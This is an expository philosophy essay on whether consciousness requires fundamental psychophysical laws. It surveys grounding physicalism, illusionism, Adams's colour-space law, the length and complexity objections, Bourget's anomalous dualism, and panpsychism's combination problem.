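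Schaffer recognises that this is true only if the root principles are already in place. But a dualist can similarly say that, given the psychophysical laws, God would have needed to create only the physical world, and the experiences would have come with it. Schaffer would answer that grounding, unlike laws of nature, holds with metaphysical necessity. However, he counts as metaphysically necessary whatever holds in every world that has our grounding principles, which makes this necessity much like nomological necessity. He accepts that a zombie world is logically possible, whereas most physicalists have wanted to deny that a possible world of any kind could have our physics without our experiences.

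Schaffer's basic account of the world therefore still includes a principle that mentions consciousness. Pautz, in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, quotes a later passage in which Schaffer says that readers may call his view "dualism" or "emergentism", so long as they recognise that it makes the mental grounded and not fundamental. Schaffer's view still differs from Chalmers's in two ways. On Schaffer's view, experiences occur in virtue of brain states instead of merely accompanying them as a matter of law, and consciousness is not an exception, because molecules and organisms also need root principles.

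*Lightweight and Heavyweight*, a reply to Schaffer in *Synthese*, questions whether the gap between physical facts and consciousness is like the gap he sees between atoms and molecules. Some opponents of physicalism don't think a molecule is anything over and above its atoms, so they see no gap there to bridge. The article argues that even those who accept Schaffer's view of molecules can hold that the gap for consciousness is special. One reason to agree is that a single rule of composition might cover molecules, chairs and planets without mentioning any of them, whereas a rule from which someone could derive facts about pain has to mention pain, or at least some feature of experience.

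A physicalist might hope to explain the grounding principles. *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), argues that if anything explains why certain facts ground consciousness, it is the essence of consciousness. For instance, part of what pain is might be that anyone whose brain is in state B has it. That would make the principle look less arbitrary. But the article maintains that an explanatory gap remains, and it suggests that grounding may contribute little to solving the mind-body problem. If the essence of consciousness has no further explanation, a basic account of the world would have to include a truth about that essence.

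### Denying that there is anything to link

Identity theorists and defenders of grounding accept that there is something it is like to be in pain, and then try to fit this into a physical account of the world. Dennett thought they went wrong by accepting it. His method, which he called heterophenomenology, begins with what people say about their experiences. An investigator treats these reports much as a reader treats a novel, recording how things are according to the speaker without assuming that any of it is true. She then looks for the brain processes that make people say and believe such things. Dennett thought that once scientists have explained these beliefs and the associated abilities, they have explained consciousness.

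The philosopher Keith Frankish developed this position in 2016 under the name "illusionism". He accepts that people have experiences only in the sense that they have states which carry information and influence what they do. He denies that these states have the felt qualities people seem to find in them. In his view, those qualities exist only in the simplified and misleading picture that introspection gives people of their own brains. Dennett compared this picture to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine without showing how it works.

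Illusionists eliminate the basic law more completely than identity theorists do. They deny that felt experience exists, so they need no law, underivable identity or root principle to connect it to brain states. They must still explain why nearly everyone is convinced of having such experience.

Chalmers also takes this task seriously. In 2018 he named it the "meta-problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining why people think and say that consciousness is hard to explain. He counts it among the easy problems because saying something is behaviour, and he thinks it may well have a solution that does not mention experience. An illusionist can use such a solution to argue against belief in experience. Suppose a man believes there is a ghost in the attic only because a hypnotist told him so. Once he learns this, he has no reason left to believe in the ghost. If something other than experience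 fully explains why people believe in experience, that belief may be no better supported.

Chalmers replies that explaining what people say would remove only the reason for believing in experience that comes from observing others. Each person also has a reason from her own case. Someone with toothache doesn't infer her pain from her complaints. This reply is awkward for anyone who thinks that experiences have no effects, because on that view the pain would have played no part in causing her belief that she is in pain. The same problem led Jackson to change his mind.

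Critics of illusionism often object that the illusion would itself be an experience. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but it is hard to see how someone could seem to herself to be in agony without being in agony. Kripke relied on the same thought when he said that anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

Illusionists answer that things can seem a certain way without any special look or feel. It may seem to a chess player that her queen is safe, which means only that she is inclined to judge so. Illusionists hold that pain seems to have a felt quality because the brain represents it as having one, and people judge accordingly. Chalmers distinguishes two senses of "represents". In the functional sense, a system represents something if it responds to it in a suitable way, which physics can explain. In the other sense, representing something means having an experience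 of it, and that experience still needs explaining. Illusionists must use only the functional sense, and no one has shown that this leads to a contradiction.

Chalmers objects that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody would if illusionism were true, and that illusionism is therefore false. Frankish can reply that people do feel pain, as long as this means that they are in a state that distracts them and that they want to end, which is close to Lewis's definition of pain. Chalmers in fact thinks that philosophers who define consciousness by its function and philosophers who deny that it exists disagree only about how to use the word. His argument will not persuade anyone who defines pain by its function. Still, few premises in philosophy are as secure as the claim that toothache has a felt quality. Illusionists would need a detailed and convincing account of how everyone came to be mistaken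 about this, and so far they have only outlines of one.

### Waiting for later science

Scientists often prefer to leave the question to future research. The physicist Brian Pippard said that even a theorist with unlimited computing power could never deduce from the laws of physics that a complex structure is aware of its own existence, a claim similar to Broad's about the archangel. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Weinberg found the matter very difficult but was inclined to disagree. He hoped that scientists who explained the physical correlates of consciousness would recognise among them a system for processing information that corresponds to experience. He admitted that this might not explain consciousness, but he thought it would come close.

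That is a reasonable hope for neuroscience, but scientists who fulfilled it would still not know whether the correspondence was a law or an identity. Dualists also point out that researchers need introspection to establish any such correspondence. In Gertler's example, a brain scan might show that someone is feeling a tickle, but only because earlier subjects reported tickles when their brains were active in the same way.

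Other philosophers hope that human understanding will change. Patricia Churchland attributes the inability to imagine how consciousness could be physical to the limits of present-day imagination, which she thinks scientific progress will overcome. Robert Van Gulick thinks zombies will no longer be conceivable once there is a good explanation of consciousness. McGinn, by contrast, holds that an explanation exists in nature but that humans may be incapable of grasping it.

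Chalmers argues that the hope that future science will explain consciousness must become one of four more definite views. Future scientists might decide that only functions need explaining, which is Dennett's position. They might settle on an identity that they cannot derive, and then their explanations would start from a principle about consciousness. They might add experience to physics, in which case physics would mention it. Otherwise they would have to derive experience from structure and dynamics, which Chalmers thinks no physics could allow. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced surprising new structures and new laws of change, but they did not introduce anything beyond structure and dynamics.

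This is persuasive about any physics that resembles today's. It is less persuasive against Nagel's suspicion that people lack the concept they would need, because nobody can survey concepts that do not exist yet. But a physicalist who relies on future concepts can only say that she expects the basic laws to account for consciousness without mentioning it, and cannot say how they will.

### What philosophers believe

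David Bourget and Chalmers run the PhilPapers survey, which asks professional philosophers for their views. In the latest one, from 2020, about 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% rejected it or leaned against it. A separate question about consciousness produced these results:

| View of consciousness | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33% |
| Dualism | 22% |
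| Identity theory | 13% |
| Panpsychism (even basic physical things have some form of experience) | 8% |
| Eliminativism (there is no consciousness) | 5% |

About 62% of the philosophers surveyed thought there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 30% thought there is not. About 37% said zombies are conceivable but impossible, 24% said they are possible, and 16% said they are not even conceivable. The most popular answer about zombies therefore fits the view that consciousness is identical to something physical, though nobody can derive the identity. Philosophers who give this answer can consistently deny that there is a basic psychophysical law, but most of them will need some principle about consciousness that they cannot explain in physical terms.

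## Whether psychophysical laws could be simple enough to be fundamental

Smart expected psychophysical laws to be numerous and complicated, and later philosophers turned each suspicion into an argument. The first argument is that there would be too many laws. People have an enormous variety of experiences, and if each kind needed its own law, the result would look more like a catalogue than basic physics. The second is that any single law would be too complicated, because its physical side would apparently have to describe something as complex as a brain state. Answering one argument would not answer the other, since a million laws might each be simple, and a single law covering every experience might still mention something too complicated for a basic law.

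Chalmers hoped that psychophysical laws would fit on the front of a T-shirt, so philosophers now use the name "T-shirt problem" for the objection that they would be too long. The philosopher Robert Adams had raised this objection nine years before Chalmers's book, in an argument for the existence of God.

### The form of a general law

Adams (1987), in *Flavors, Colors, and God*, asks why red things look the way they do and not the way yellow things do. The usual answer is that light from an apple reaches the retina, which sends signals that produce a pattern of electrical activity in the brain, which he calls R. Adams accepts this, but he points out that it explains one correlation by means of another. It doesn't explain why R goes with the look of red rather than the look of yellow, a foul smell or no experience at all. Scientists often explain correlations, such as why water boils at a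 lower temperature in Denver than in Los Angeles. To explain why R goes with the look of red, they would need a more general law from which this pairing follows.

Medieval followers of Aristotle had a different kind of explanation, on which the redness on the apple passes a likeness of itself through the air and the eye to the mind, so the match between the apple's colour and our experience of it is no accident. Galileo and his successors gave this up because they wanted to explain nature by sizes, shapes and motions, which they could measure. Adams thinks they were right, but adds that they moved colours and flavours into the mind partly because these qualities did not fit into a mathematical physics. He thinks anyone looking for a psychophysical law now faces the same difficulty.

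He suggests that such a law would have this form:

If F(p) = S(q), then p causes q.

Here p is a physical state and q an experience. F assigns p a number, or a short list of numbers, based on its physical properties, and S does the same for q based on how it feels. As a deliberately crude example, Adams lets F(p) be the voltage of an electrical discharge. A car's spark plugs would then have experiences too, and a mechanic might make them see yellow by supplying the right voltage. Adams is willing to suppose that someone could find a better F, which would be zero everywhere outside nervous systems.

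He thinks the decisive difficulty lies with S, because its numbers have to come from the experiences themselves. Suppose a scientist assigns the look of red the number 7 only because the brain state that produces it has the number 7. Then F(p) and S(q) are equal by stipulation, and the law only restates the correlation it was supposed to explain.

### Twelve numbers for a million colours

Colour is the most promising case. Suppose someone can distinguish 100 steps between red and green, 100 between yellow and blue, and 100 between black and white, and that every combination is possible. She can then see a million colours (100 × 100 × 100). Pairing each colour separately with a brain state would take a million laws.

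But suppose that the brain states also vary in three ways, so that three numbers n₁, n₂ and n₃ describe each of them. They might be the levels of activity in three groups of neurons. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the position of the experienced colour on its three scales. The simplest rule that takes one set of numbers to the other is a linear map plus an offset:

e₁ = a₁₁n₁ + a₁₂n₂ + a₁₃n₃ + b₁

e₂ = a₂₁n₁ + a₂₂n₂ + a₂₃n₃ + b₂

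e₃ = a₃₁n₁ + a₃₂n₂ + a₃₃n₃ + b₃

There are nine a's and three b's, so twelve numbers replace the million laws. Four colours are enough to find all twelve, since each supplies three equations, provided the four brain states do not lie in one plane. The rule then predicts the other 999,996 colours. If the fifth colour did not fit, the true rule might be curved. A curved rule that added the squares and products of the n's would need 30 numbers instead of 12, which is still very few.

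This rule also meets the demand that S be independent of F, because people can arrange colours by similarity without knowing anything about brains. In *How Is (Constitutive) Primitive Russellian Monism Better Than Dualism?*, Pautz gives a possible principle of the same kind for V4, an area of the visual cortex. Someone whose V4 is in state N experiences the colour f(N), where f preserves similarities, so neighbouring states of V4 go with neighbouring colours. He draws on brain research that Brouwer and Heeger published in 2009.

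Besides the twelve numbers, the law would have to include a statement that e₁ runs from red to green, meaning the colours as people experience them. Otherwise the same equations would hold in a world where the two ends of the scale were swapped. This statement adds only a few terms to the law.

### Smells, pains and thoughts

Adams allows that sounds might have a space of their own, with pitch and loudness among its dimensions. He is much more doubtful about the other senses. He knows of no natural order for the flavours of chocolate, anise and hazelnut. Degrees of warmth form a scale, but he cannot think of one that would also contain a moderate coolness and a gentle stroking of the skin. Even if every sense had its own scale, a fully general law would have to relate the senses to each other, and he thinks the taste of anise surely does not come between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulfide.

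That example is a little unfair, because the contents of a space with many dimensions need not lie in a row. Colours could take up three dimensions, sounds two or more, and smells some others. A person's whole experience of looking at the sky while smelling rotten eggs would then be one point in the space, and anise would not have to lie between the blue and the smell.

The problem is the number of dimensions, because a linear map plus an offset needs d × (d + 1) numbers when each side has d dimensions. That is 12 numbers for three dimensions, 420 for twenty and 10,100 for a hundred, and nobody knows how many dimensions smell alone would require. Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, quotes Noa Latham's 2000 reply to the proposal of a common space. Latham thought that such a space would still have "an enormous number of fundamental phenomenal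 parameters", which would be no better than an enormous number of laws, and that the physical side would probably need a great many variables too.

Physics is not perfectly economical either. The standard model of particle physics contains about two dozen constants that physicists have to measure because they cannot derive them. A psychophysical law with 420 constants would be much less economical than that, but far more economical than Broad's one law for each kind of sense-quality. How serious Latham's objection is depends on how many constants the law would actually need, which is unknown.

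Pautz suggests the principle that pain becomes more intense as activity increases in S1, a region of the cortex that receives signals from the body. But pains also differ in quality, such as burning, throbbing or dull, and in where they are felt, so a law about intensity would cover only part of what people feel.

Thoughts are harder still to capture in a simple law. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking that today is Tuesday feels any different from thinking that it is Wednesday. If it does, psychophysical laws would have to cover such differences, and thoughts don't seem to form a space. They have parts, which people can combine without limit, as they combine words into sentences. A law for thoughts might therefore have to work like a grammar, generating endless thoughts from a finite stock of concepts. It would be much shorter than a list of thoughts, but it would still have to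 pair each concept with something physical, and people have thousands of concepts.

A dualist could give up the common space and accept a separate law for each sense. Adams has a better objection to this than the one about anise. According to the opponent-process theory of colour vision, the visual system compares signals in opposed pairs, such as red against green. This may explain why one pattern of firing suits orange better than red, but only if we already assume that the process produces experiences of colour. It does not explain why those neurons produce colours and not smells. If each sense had its own law, the kind of experience it produces would have no further explanation.

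Pautz argues that the brain states that go with seeing red and smelling citrus are physically quite alike. They occur in different places, but both are patterns of firing in the same types of neurons. Yet the two experiences belong to families with nothing in common, and a smell isn't even slightly closer to red than to blue. In a law like the one for colours, small physical differences make small differences to experience, but this seems not to hold between the senses. A defender of such laws can answer that physical similarity depends on what one compares. Two groups of neurons might fire alike and still be connected to the rest of the brain in very different ways. This answer helps only if the law can describe the relevant connections briefly.

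Adams concludes that no scientific law will explain the pairings and that God's choice is the best explanation available. He presents this as one consideration in favour of theism, not a proof. It is unclear how much this explanation would shorten the account, because God's choice would have to settle every pairing, and a full description of it would be as long as the list of laws unless God followed a general rule. That rule would then be what a dualist was looking for. But a theist can reply that people do not expect a person's choices to be as simple as a law of nature.

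### Whether the known correlations show a pattern

Bourget (2017), in *Anomalous Dualism*, calls the search for a general rule linking brain states to experiences "the mapping problem". The rule has to describe brain states in physical terms and experiences in terms of what they are like. Saying that each brain state produces whatever experience goes with it is not enough. He also points out that a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee a rule, since the same brain state might always come with the same experience even though no statement of finite length captured all the pairings.

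He thinks neuroscientists have found many correlations and a few local patterns, such as the one for colour. Apart from those patterns, he says, the known pairings would "jump all over the place" if someone plotted them on a graph. The more correlations neuroscientists find without a general rule, the more reason he sees to think there isn't one.

Representationalism seems to supply the rule. On this theory, experiencing red is representing redness in a certain way. Suppose a brain represents a quality by reliably detecting it and making the information available to the rest of the mind. This suggests one short law for all experiences: a person experiences a quality Q if and only if her brain represents Q in this way.

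Bourget argues that this law is too good to be true. If an investigator uses it to predict what a woman will experience, he might find that her brain is detecting a surface's tendency to reflect light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres. The law then implies that she experiences that tendency, but not how it looks to her. To conclude that she sees red, the investigator also needs to know how surfaces with that tendency look. He knows this from his own experience, so he can easily overlook that it doesn't follow from the law. The law would have to be that a person experiences f(Q) when her brain detects Q, where f turns physical descriptions of qualities into descriptions of how they look, sound or smell. Nobody has proposed an f of this kind, and finding one is the mapping problem again.

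This seems right about representationalism. The argument from the disorder of the known correlations is weaker. Nineteenth-century spectroscopists measured many lines in the light that glowing elements give off, and those lines looked disorderly too. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that four lines of hydrogen fit the formula λ = Bn²/(n² − 4), where λ is the wavelength, B is a constant and n is 3, 4, 5 or 6. Forty years later, quantum mechanics gave physicists a single theory for the spectra of all the elements. A large collection of facts with no visible pattern can therefore follow from simple basic laws. However, the spectroscopists had precise wavelengths, and nobody has comparable measurements of smells or moods. It's therefore hard to tell whether the known correlations have no pattern or just haven't been measured precisely enough to show one.

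Pautz agrees with Bourget that a T-shirt law is very unlikely. He contrasts it with a "messy" view, on which principles such as those about V4 and S1 are basic. A few general rules could replace these principles only if, together with the laws of physics, they implied every detail about V4, S1 and the rest. Until someone sketches how they could, he finds this no more plausible than the idea that the basic axioms of arithmetic imply the laws of physics.

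### What research could be expected to find

Bennett (2021), in *Why I am not a dualist*, thinks that dualists cannot settle for the messy view. She argues that a minimally plausible dualism has to derive the "teeming mess" of experiences and correlations from a few basic experiential properties and a few basic laws. Nobody has found these properties and laws, so dualists have to expect that research will reveal them. Bennett finds it odd to be so hopeful about this while being certain, as dualists are, that research could never reveal a physical explanation of consciousness.

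Dualists can explain part of this attitude. Chalmers's argument from structure and dynamics, if sound, rules out a physical explanation of consciousness, but it doesn't rule out discovering psychophysical laws, which would not have to be derived from physics. Researchers could look for these laws as they look for other basic laws, by collecting correlations and preferring the simplest rule that fits.

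Still, the reply shows only that a small set of laws is possible, and Bennett is right that dualists have little evidence that such a set exists. A dualist who says that future scientists will find simple laws is relying on results that nobody has, as is a physicalist who says that they will explain consciousness. Bennett also argues that the laws would not help much even if they existed, because one of the two forms she considers makes no progress on the hard problem and the other replaces it with a problem that is just as hard.

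### The physical side of a single law

Even a dualist who needed only one law would have to decide what to put on its physical side. Schaffer develops this objection in his 2020 draft, building on Smart. He makes clear that he is not complaining that such laws mention experience, which would beg the question. He writes a psychophysical law in the form "It is a basic law that anything in physical state P has experience E", and asks what P could be. Leaving out some connecting steps, his argument is:

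1. P must be natural enough to appear in a basic law.
2. P must be what human experience is actually correlated with.
3. Nothing meets both conditions.
4. So there are no basic psychophysical laws.

In support of the first premise, Schaffer says that properties such as being alive do not belong in basic laws. In the mathematician John von Neumann's version of quantum mechanics, a system follows one rule until someone measures it and another rule when they do. Physicists such as John Bell objected that "measurement" has no place in a basic law. The firing of neurons is a high-level property of the same sort, and these physicists would be even less inclined to accept a law under which quantum systems behave differently whenever somebody's visual cortex becomes active.

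A dualist might try to avoid the word "neuron" by listing every arrangement of particles that amounts to the right kind of firing. P would then be "arrangement 1 or arrangement 2 or arrangement 3 or ...". Every term in this list comes from basic physics, but the list has no unity. Fodor refused to accept a similar list, of everything that can serve as money, in a law of any kind. The arrangements that have accompanied pain in human beings would make the list long enough for Schaffer's argument, even without those in mollusks or Martians.

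The second premise excludes laws that are simple but irrelevant. For example, the law "Anything with one unit of negative charge is in pain" has a simple physical side. It implies that electrons are in pain but leaves open whether a person with a burnt hand is. The known correlations between experiences and physical states are in people, so a law that doesn't cover people cannot explain those correlations.

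The third premise rests on the fact that human beings are medium-sized. Basic physics includes properties of particles, and perhaps of the universe as a whole, but Schaffer thinks it includes none that single out the states of medium-sized things such as brains. He calls this claim empirical and "vastly plausible".

The premise is less secure than that suggests, because a property can have a simple definition even if many different arrangements produce it. Countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same total kinetic energy, but this energy is just the sum of ½mv² over all the molecules. Schaffer himself allows some derived quantities into basic laws if they are exact and make the laws simpler overall. In F = ma, for example, F is the sum of the separate forces on a body, and a is a rate of change. So the third premise is true only if no short formula, in the terms of basic physics,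 picks out the states that go with pain. Nobody has such a formula, and nothing about neurons suggests that one is likely. But the premise still rests on a prediction about what researchers will find, and a dualist may reasonably predict otherwise.

### Four ways of escaping the argument

Schaffer calls naturalistic dualism "tame" if it adds psychophysical laws to the laws of physics and changes nothing else. He sees four ways to avoid his argument, but each gives up tameness and, in his view, makes dualism less plausible.

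The dualist could allow high-level properties into basic laws, as Broad did, and this requires no new physics. Schaffer thinks dualists who do this can no longer claim that their view is scientifically respectable, since it conflicts with how scientists understand basic laws. Some philosophical accounts of laws also exclude such properties. A dualist can reply, as they can to Smart, that this evidence comes only from laws about matter.

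Another option is to split the long list into separate laws, one for each arrangement of particles. The physical side of each law would then be simple enough to answer the complaint about complexity, but the complaint about length would be at its most severe. Suppose that just 1,000 atoms in a firing neuron could each be in either of two places without affecting the firing. They could be arranged in 2<sup>1000</sup> ways, which is about 1 followed by 301 zeros, and the dualist would need that many laws for one kind of pain. Schaffer also objects that these laws would treat the arrangements as unrelated, so it would be a coincidence that they all produce pain.

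Panpsychists attribute experience, or something like it, to particles, so that a basic law can have a simple physical side. They then need further principles to get from the experiences of particles to those of people. Schaffer argues that if these principles are basic laws, they have to mention complicated combinations of tiny experiences, and the problem of complexity returns. If the principles are identities or grounding principles, physicalists can ask why they can't use the same kinds of principles to get from neurons to pain.

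Finally, the dualist could suppose that physics is fundamentally about information, and that experience correlates with some measure of how a system integrates information. Schaffer points out that this requires speculative views about both physics and consciousness. He also doubts that it works, because the basic items in such a physics would be single bits, and any measure that matched human experience would be an abstract property of a vast number of them. He quotes William Seager's remark that treating a functional property as basic is like treating "being a telephone" as a fundamental feature of the world. Here too, much depends on whether the measure has a short, exact definition, as the energy of a gas does.

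### Dualism without strict laws

Bourget thinks dualists should stop looking for psychophysical laws. Davidson had combined physicalism with the denial that strict laws connect the mental and the physical. Bourget combines the same denial with dualism, a position he calls anomalous dualism and believes nobody had explored before. On this view, brain states still cause experiences, but not by deterministic laws, so there is no general rule to find.

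This has to be consistent with how regularly brain states and experiences occur together. To show that it could be, Bourget describes what he calls the random theory. The first time a physical property occurs, it becomes linked at random to some experiential property, and after that the two always occur together, everywhere. For example, when the brain state R first occurred, it happened to become linked to the look of red, though it might have become linked to the look of yellow, and it has gone with red ever since. The links must meet two conditions. Physical properties that are present together when the links form must be linked to experiences that are consistent with each other. And if having one physical property guarantees having another, the experience linked to the first must guarantee the one linked to the second.

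Bourget admits that the details are obviously implausible and offers the theory only as proof that such a view is possible. Its striking advantage is that it would explain the apparent disorder of the correlations. Most theories of consciousness treat this disorder as something that later research will remove, but we should expect it if the pairings came from a lottery. The theory also answers the complaint about length, because a million pairings of brain states with colours would be accidents of history, like the positions of the stars, which nobody expects the basic laws to list.

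Schaffer, responding to the version that Bourget published in 2020, asks what keeps the links in place. If R occurs on a distant planet a billion years after its first appearance, something has to ensure that it goes with red there too. Without a law or some other connection, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the pairing never changed. He makes a similar objection to any dualism without laws. The only alternative he sees is that God arranged in advance for the physical and the mental to keep in step, which he doesn't consider a serious scientific option.

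Bourget's most natural answer would be that the permanence of the links is itself a law: once a physical property has become linked to an experience, the two always occur together. This law is short, but it has no exceptions and it mentions experience, so it would be a strict psychophysical law of the kind the theory was supposed to avoid. The theory would then be less anomalous than its name suggests. It would also be more useful to Chalmers, because it would show that the laws could be simple even if the pairings between physical properties and experiences are not.

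### Whether physicalists do better

Some dualists reply that their opponents have the same difficulty. Closer to Truth's *Kind's Dualism 2.0* reports an argument that the dualist Amy Kind made in a 2023 debate with Daniel Stoljar. She argues that physicalists have made little progress in specifying conscious states precisely in physical or functional terms, and concludes that dualism is no worse off than its competitors. She is right about the lack of progress, but physicalists don't need the specifications to be short. A full physical account of digestion would fill many volumes, and this is not a problem because nobody thinks the account belongs among the basic laws. Only those who think the connection between physical states and experience is fundamental have a reason to expect it to be simple.

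Gertler challenges the common physicalist argument that dualists carry a special burden of proof because physicalism is simpler. She argues that this objection to dualism depends on substantial assumptions that no empirical evidence could justify. Her argument may weaken the general presumption in favour of physicalism, but it does not give dualists the compact laws that Chalmers hoped for.

Physicalists who rely on grounding need basic principles about experience. Schaffer, who is one of them, thinks his view avoids the problem of the physical correlate. Some grounding principles lead from chemistry to life, so nobody expects such principles to mention only particles, and one that leads from neurons to pain is acceptable. He sees no similar constraint on grounding that would cause trouble, and invites his critics to find one.

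He concedes that the length problem is different. He expects the basic principles of grounding, like the basic laws of nature, to form a compact system. If no short statement covers the correlations between brains and experiences, then no short grounding principle covers them either, so he calls the problem serious for his form of physicalism too.

Pautz thinks this is bound to happen. In his view, two theories with the same basic principles are equally complex, even if one adds that the principles could not have been otherwise. He measures a theory's complexity by its length when stated in basic terms, and calling the principles necessary doesn't shorten them. He adds that it would be absurd to believe, for the sake of a simpler theory, that the universe had to begin exactly as it did. So if a dualist needs a principle that maps states of V4 to colours, a physicalist who holds that the states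 merely ground the experiences needs one of the same length.

Identity theorists are in a stronger position, as both Schaffer and Pautz recognise, because an identity leaves no correlation to explain. Adams (1995), in *Qualia*, reports that David Lewis made this point against the argument for God. Adams's 1987 paper had already replied that even if seeing red is being in state R, one can still ask why being in R seems to a person the way it does, rather than the way being in the state for yellow does.

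That question won't persuade an identity theorist who already accepts that nobody can derive the identities. But similar questions arise about yellow, anise and warmth, so the identity theorist could need as many underivable identities as the dualist needs laws.

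## Attempts to state a basic law: panpsychism and integrated information theory

Schaffer argued that nothing simple enough for a basic law matches human experience. Panpsychists and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi have looked for something that does. Panpsychists place experience, or its ingredients, in the most basic things physicists know of. Tononi looked for an exact quantity that would distinguish conscious systems from everything else, and his integrated information theory is the most detailed proposal of that kind.

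### What matter is like in itself

Physicists characterise an electron by what it does. Its mass is a tendency to resist acceleration and attract other masses, and its charge is a tendency to repel other electrons and attract protons. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell concluded that physics reveals the structure of the world but not the nature of whatever has that structure. In *Real materialism*, Strawson (2002) quotes another of Russell's remarks about the physical world, that "it is only its mathematical properties that we can discover". Strawson thinks this exaggerates a little, since people may know something of what space and time are like in themselves. But he agrees with Russell that experience is a clear exception to our ignorance, because in having experiences people know a part of the world as it is in itself.

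Russellian monists argue that something must have the mass and charge that physicists describe, and that experience is the only thing whose inner nature anybody knows, so perhaps experience fills the role of mass or charge. The panpsychists among them think there is something it is like to be an electron, though presumably something very simple. Others attribute to electrons only protophenomenal properties, the simpler ingredients of experience that Chalmers allowed for.

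Pautz (2015), in *A Dilemma for Russellian Monists about Consciousness*, explains the idea with an imaginary world of little yellow people made of pixels. They cannot see single pixels, but their scientists work out that pixels have properties X, Y and Z, which obey certain laws. The scientists don't know what these properties are, and they cannot understand how such seemingly colourless properties could produce a yellow face. Some of them argue that the yellow must be something extra. But suppose X is yellowness. Anyone who knew this, and knew where the pixels were, could work out that the faces are yellow without needing a law that connects pixels with faces.

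Russellian monists hope to do without a psychophysical law in the same way. A law of the form E = f(P) connects two different things, a physical state and an experience. If charge is a form of experience, the existing laws about charge are already laws about experience. Chalmers points out that this view leaves the laws of physics and causal closure intact. It also explains why Mary could not work out what red is like, because her books described only what matter does. If they had also described its inner nature, she might have been able to.

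On this view, the equations of physics need no new term, but a full account of what their terms refer to would have to mention experience or its ingredients. This makes it hard to answer with a plain yes or no whether the fundamental laws mention consciousness.

Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, argues from simplicity that an electron's inner nature has something to do with experience. The only thing anyone knows about the inner nature of matter is that some of it, in brains, is conscious, so the simplest hypothesis, he says, is to "colour in the rest of the world with the same pen". Taylor, in *Is Panpsychism Simple?*, replies that simplicity gives us good reason to reject panpsychism. Brains are also a poor guide to electrons, because they are very unusual pieces of matter and the only ones anybody knows from the inside. Goff's argument would be stronger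 if a world with only one kind of inner nature could account for human experience on its own.

### A hundred feelings and one more

Panpsychists have to explain how the tiny experiences of particles make up the experience of a person. William James raised the difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If twelve men are each given one word of a sentence, he wrote, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence, however intently each man thinks of his word. He argued that a hundred feelings packed together likewise remain a hundred separate feelings, and that a hundred-and-first feeling, belonging to the group, would be a new fact. James allowed that the hundred might be a signal for its creation "by a curious physical law", but he thought nobody could deduce the new feeling from the original hundred.

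Philosophers now call this the combination problem, and Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides it into three. The first problem is how a large subject could be made up of many small ones. The second is how a handful of basic qualities could yield every colour, smell and taste. There should be only a handful because physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties. The third is why experience lacks the structure of the brain. If the small experiences are the inner nature of particles, they should be arranged as the particles are, and a combination of them should have the brain's structure. But someone looking at a clear sky experiences a smooth expanse of blue, in which nothing corresponds to billions of separate cells. Chalmers thinks this mismatch is one of the more powerful objections to Russellian monism.

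Goff concentrates on subjects. Imagine seven people, each of whom sees one colour of the spectrum. It doesn't follow that there is an eighth who sees white. He turns this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For any group of subjects with certain experiences, one can conceive of just those subjects existing, and no further subject.
2. Whatever people can coherently conceive of is possible, provided that they completely understand what they are conceiving of.
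3. People completely understand an experience when they think of it in terms of how it feels.
4. So any group of subjects could have existed without a further subject, and their existence alone cannot account for one.

Goff once contrasted the seven people with seven Lego bricks, because he thought it incoherent to imagine the bricks stacked up without a tower. He later withdrew this claim, since a philosopher who denies that bricks ever compose anything may be wrong but isn't contradicting himself. Goff now says the two cases differ because our concept of a Lego brick doesn't reveal what plastic really is, so what we can conceive about bricks is a poor guide to what is possible.

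Physicalists reject premise 3, and Papineau gave good reasons for doing so. Panpsychists can't easily join them, because most came to panpsychism through arguments such as the zombie argument, which on Goff's account depend on the same premise. A version of the zombie argument also applies to their own view. Goff's *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* (2024) describes "micro-experiential zombies", physical duplicates of human beings in which the smallest parts are all conscious but nothing larger is. They seem about as conceivable as ordinary zombies. If the possibility of ordinary zombies refutes physicalism, the possibility of micro-experiential zombies would refute the claim that particles' experiences are enough for ours.

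### Whether combination needs a law

A panpsychist could accept James's curious law as a basic law of nature: when conscious particles come together in a certain arrangement, a further consciousness appears. Seager (2010), in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*, thinks this removes the reason for being a panpsychist. If a law can produce a new experience from smaller ones, a law could equally produce it from matter that has no experience at all, and there would be no need to suppose that electrons have feelings. Goff replies that panpsychism would still be the more unified view, because all basic properties would be of one kind. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the law any shorter, since the law must still specify which arrangements of particles yield a person.

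Seager would rather have the large experience follow from the small ones, and he starts by comparing experience to mass. A rock's mass depends only on the masses of its parts and how they interact. A hydrogen atom, for example, has slightly less mass than a separate proton and electron, because it would take energy to pull them apart. A whole can also have no net charge even though all its parts are charged, because positive and negative charges cancel. Similarly, every particle of a rock might have experience while the rock itself has none. But physicists can explain how masses combine, and nobody has a comparable account for feelings. And if feelings did combine like masses, the combined feeling would do nothing that its parts weren't already doing.

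Seager therefore proposes "combinatorial infusion", in which small experiences merge into a larger one and cease to exist separately. He compares this to the formation of a black hole. All sorts of matter can collapse into one, but according to classical theory the result has no parts, only a mass, a charge and an angular momentum. James's objection doesn't apply to infusion, because it assumes that each feeling in a group stays the feeling it always was.

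The analogy shows that this sort of merging makes sense, but general relativity already implies how a black hole forms. Chalmers asks what plays that part for experience. If experiences merge only when their physical counterparts do, the best candidate is quantum entanglement, in which several particles share a single state. But the brain doesn't seem to maintain stable entanglement on the scale required, and the structure of a quantum state is nothing like that of a visual field. If experiences can merge without a physical merger, a law has to specify when they do. Seager admits that there is little evidence of physical infusion in the brain, and suggests that neurons firing in synchrony might accompany mental infusion. A rule linking the two would be the kind of psychophysical law that naturalistic dualists want.

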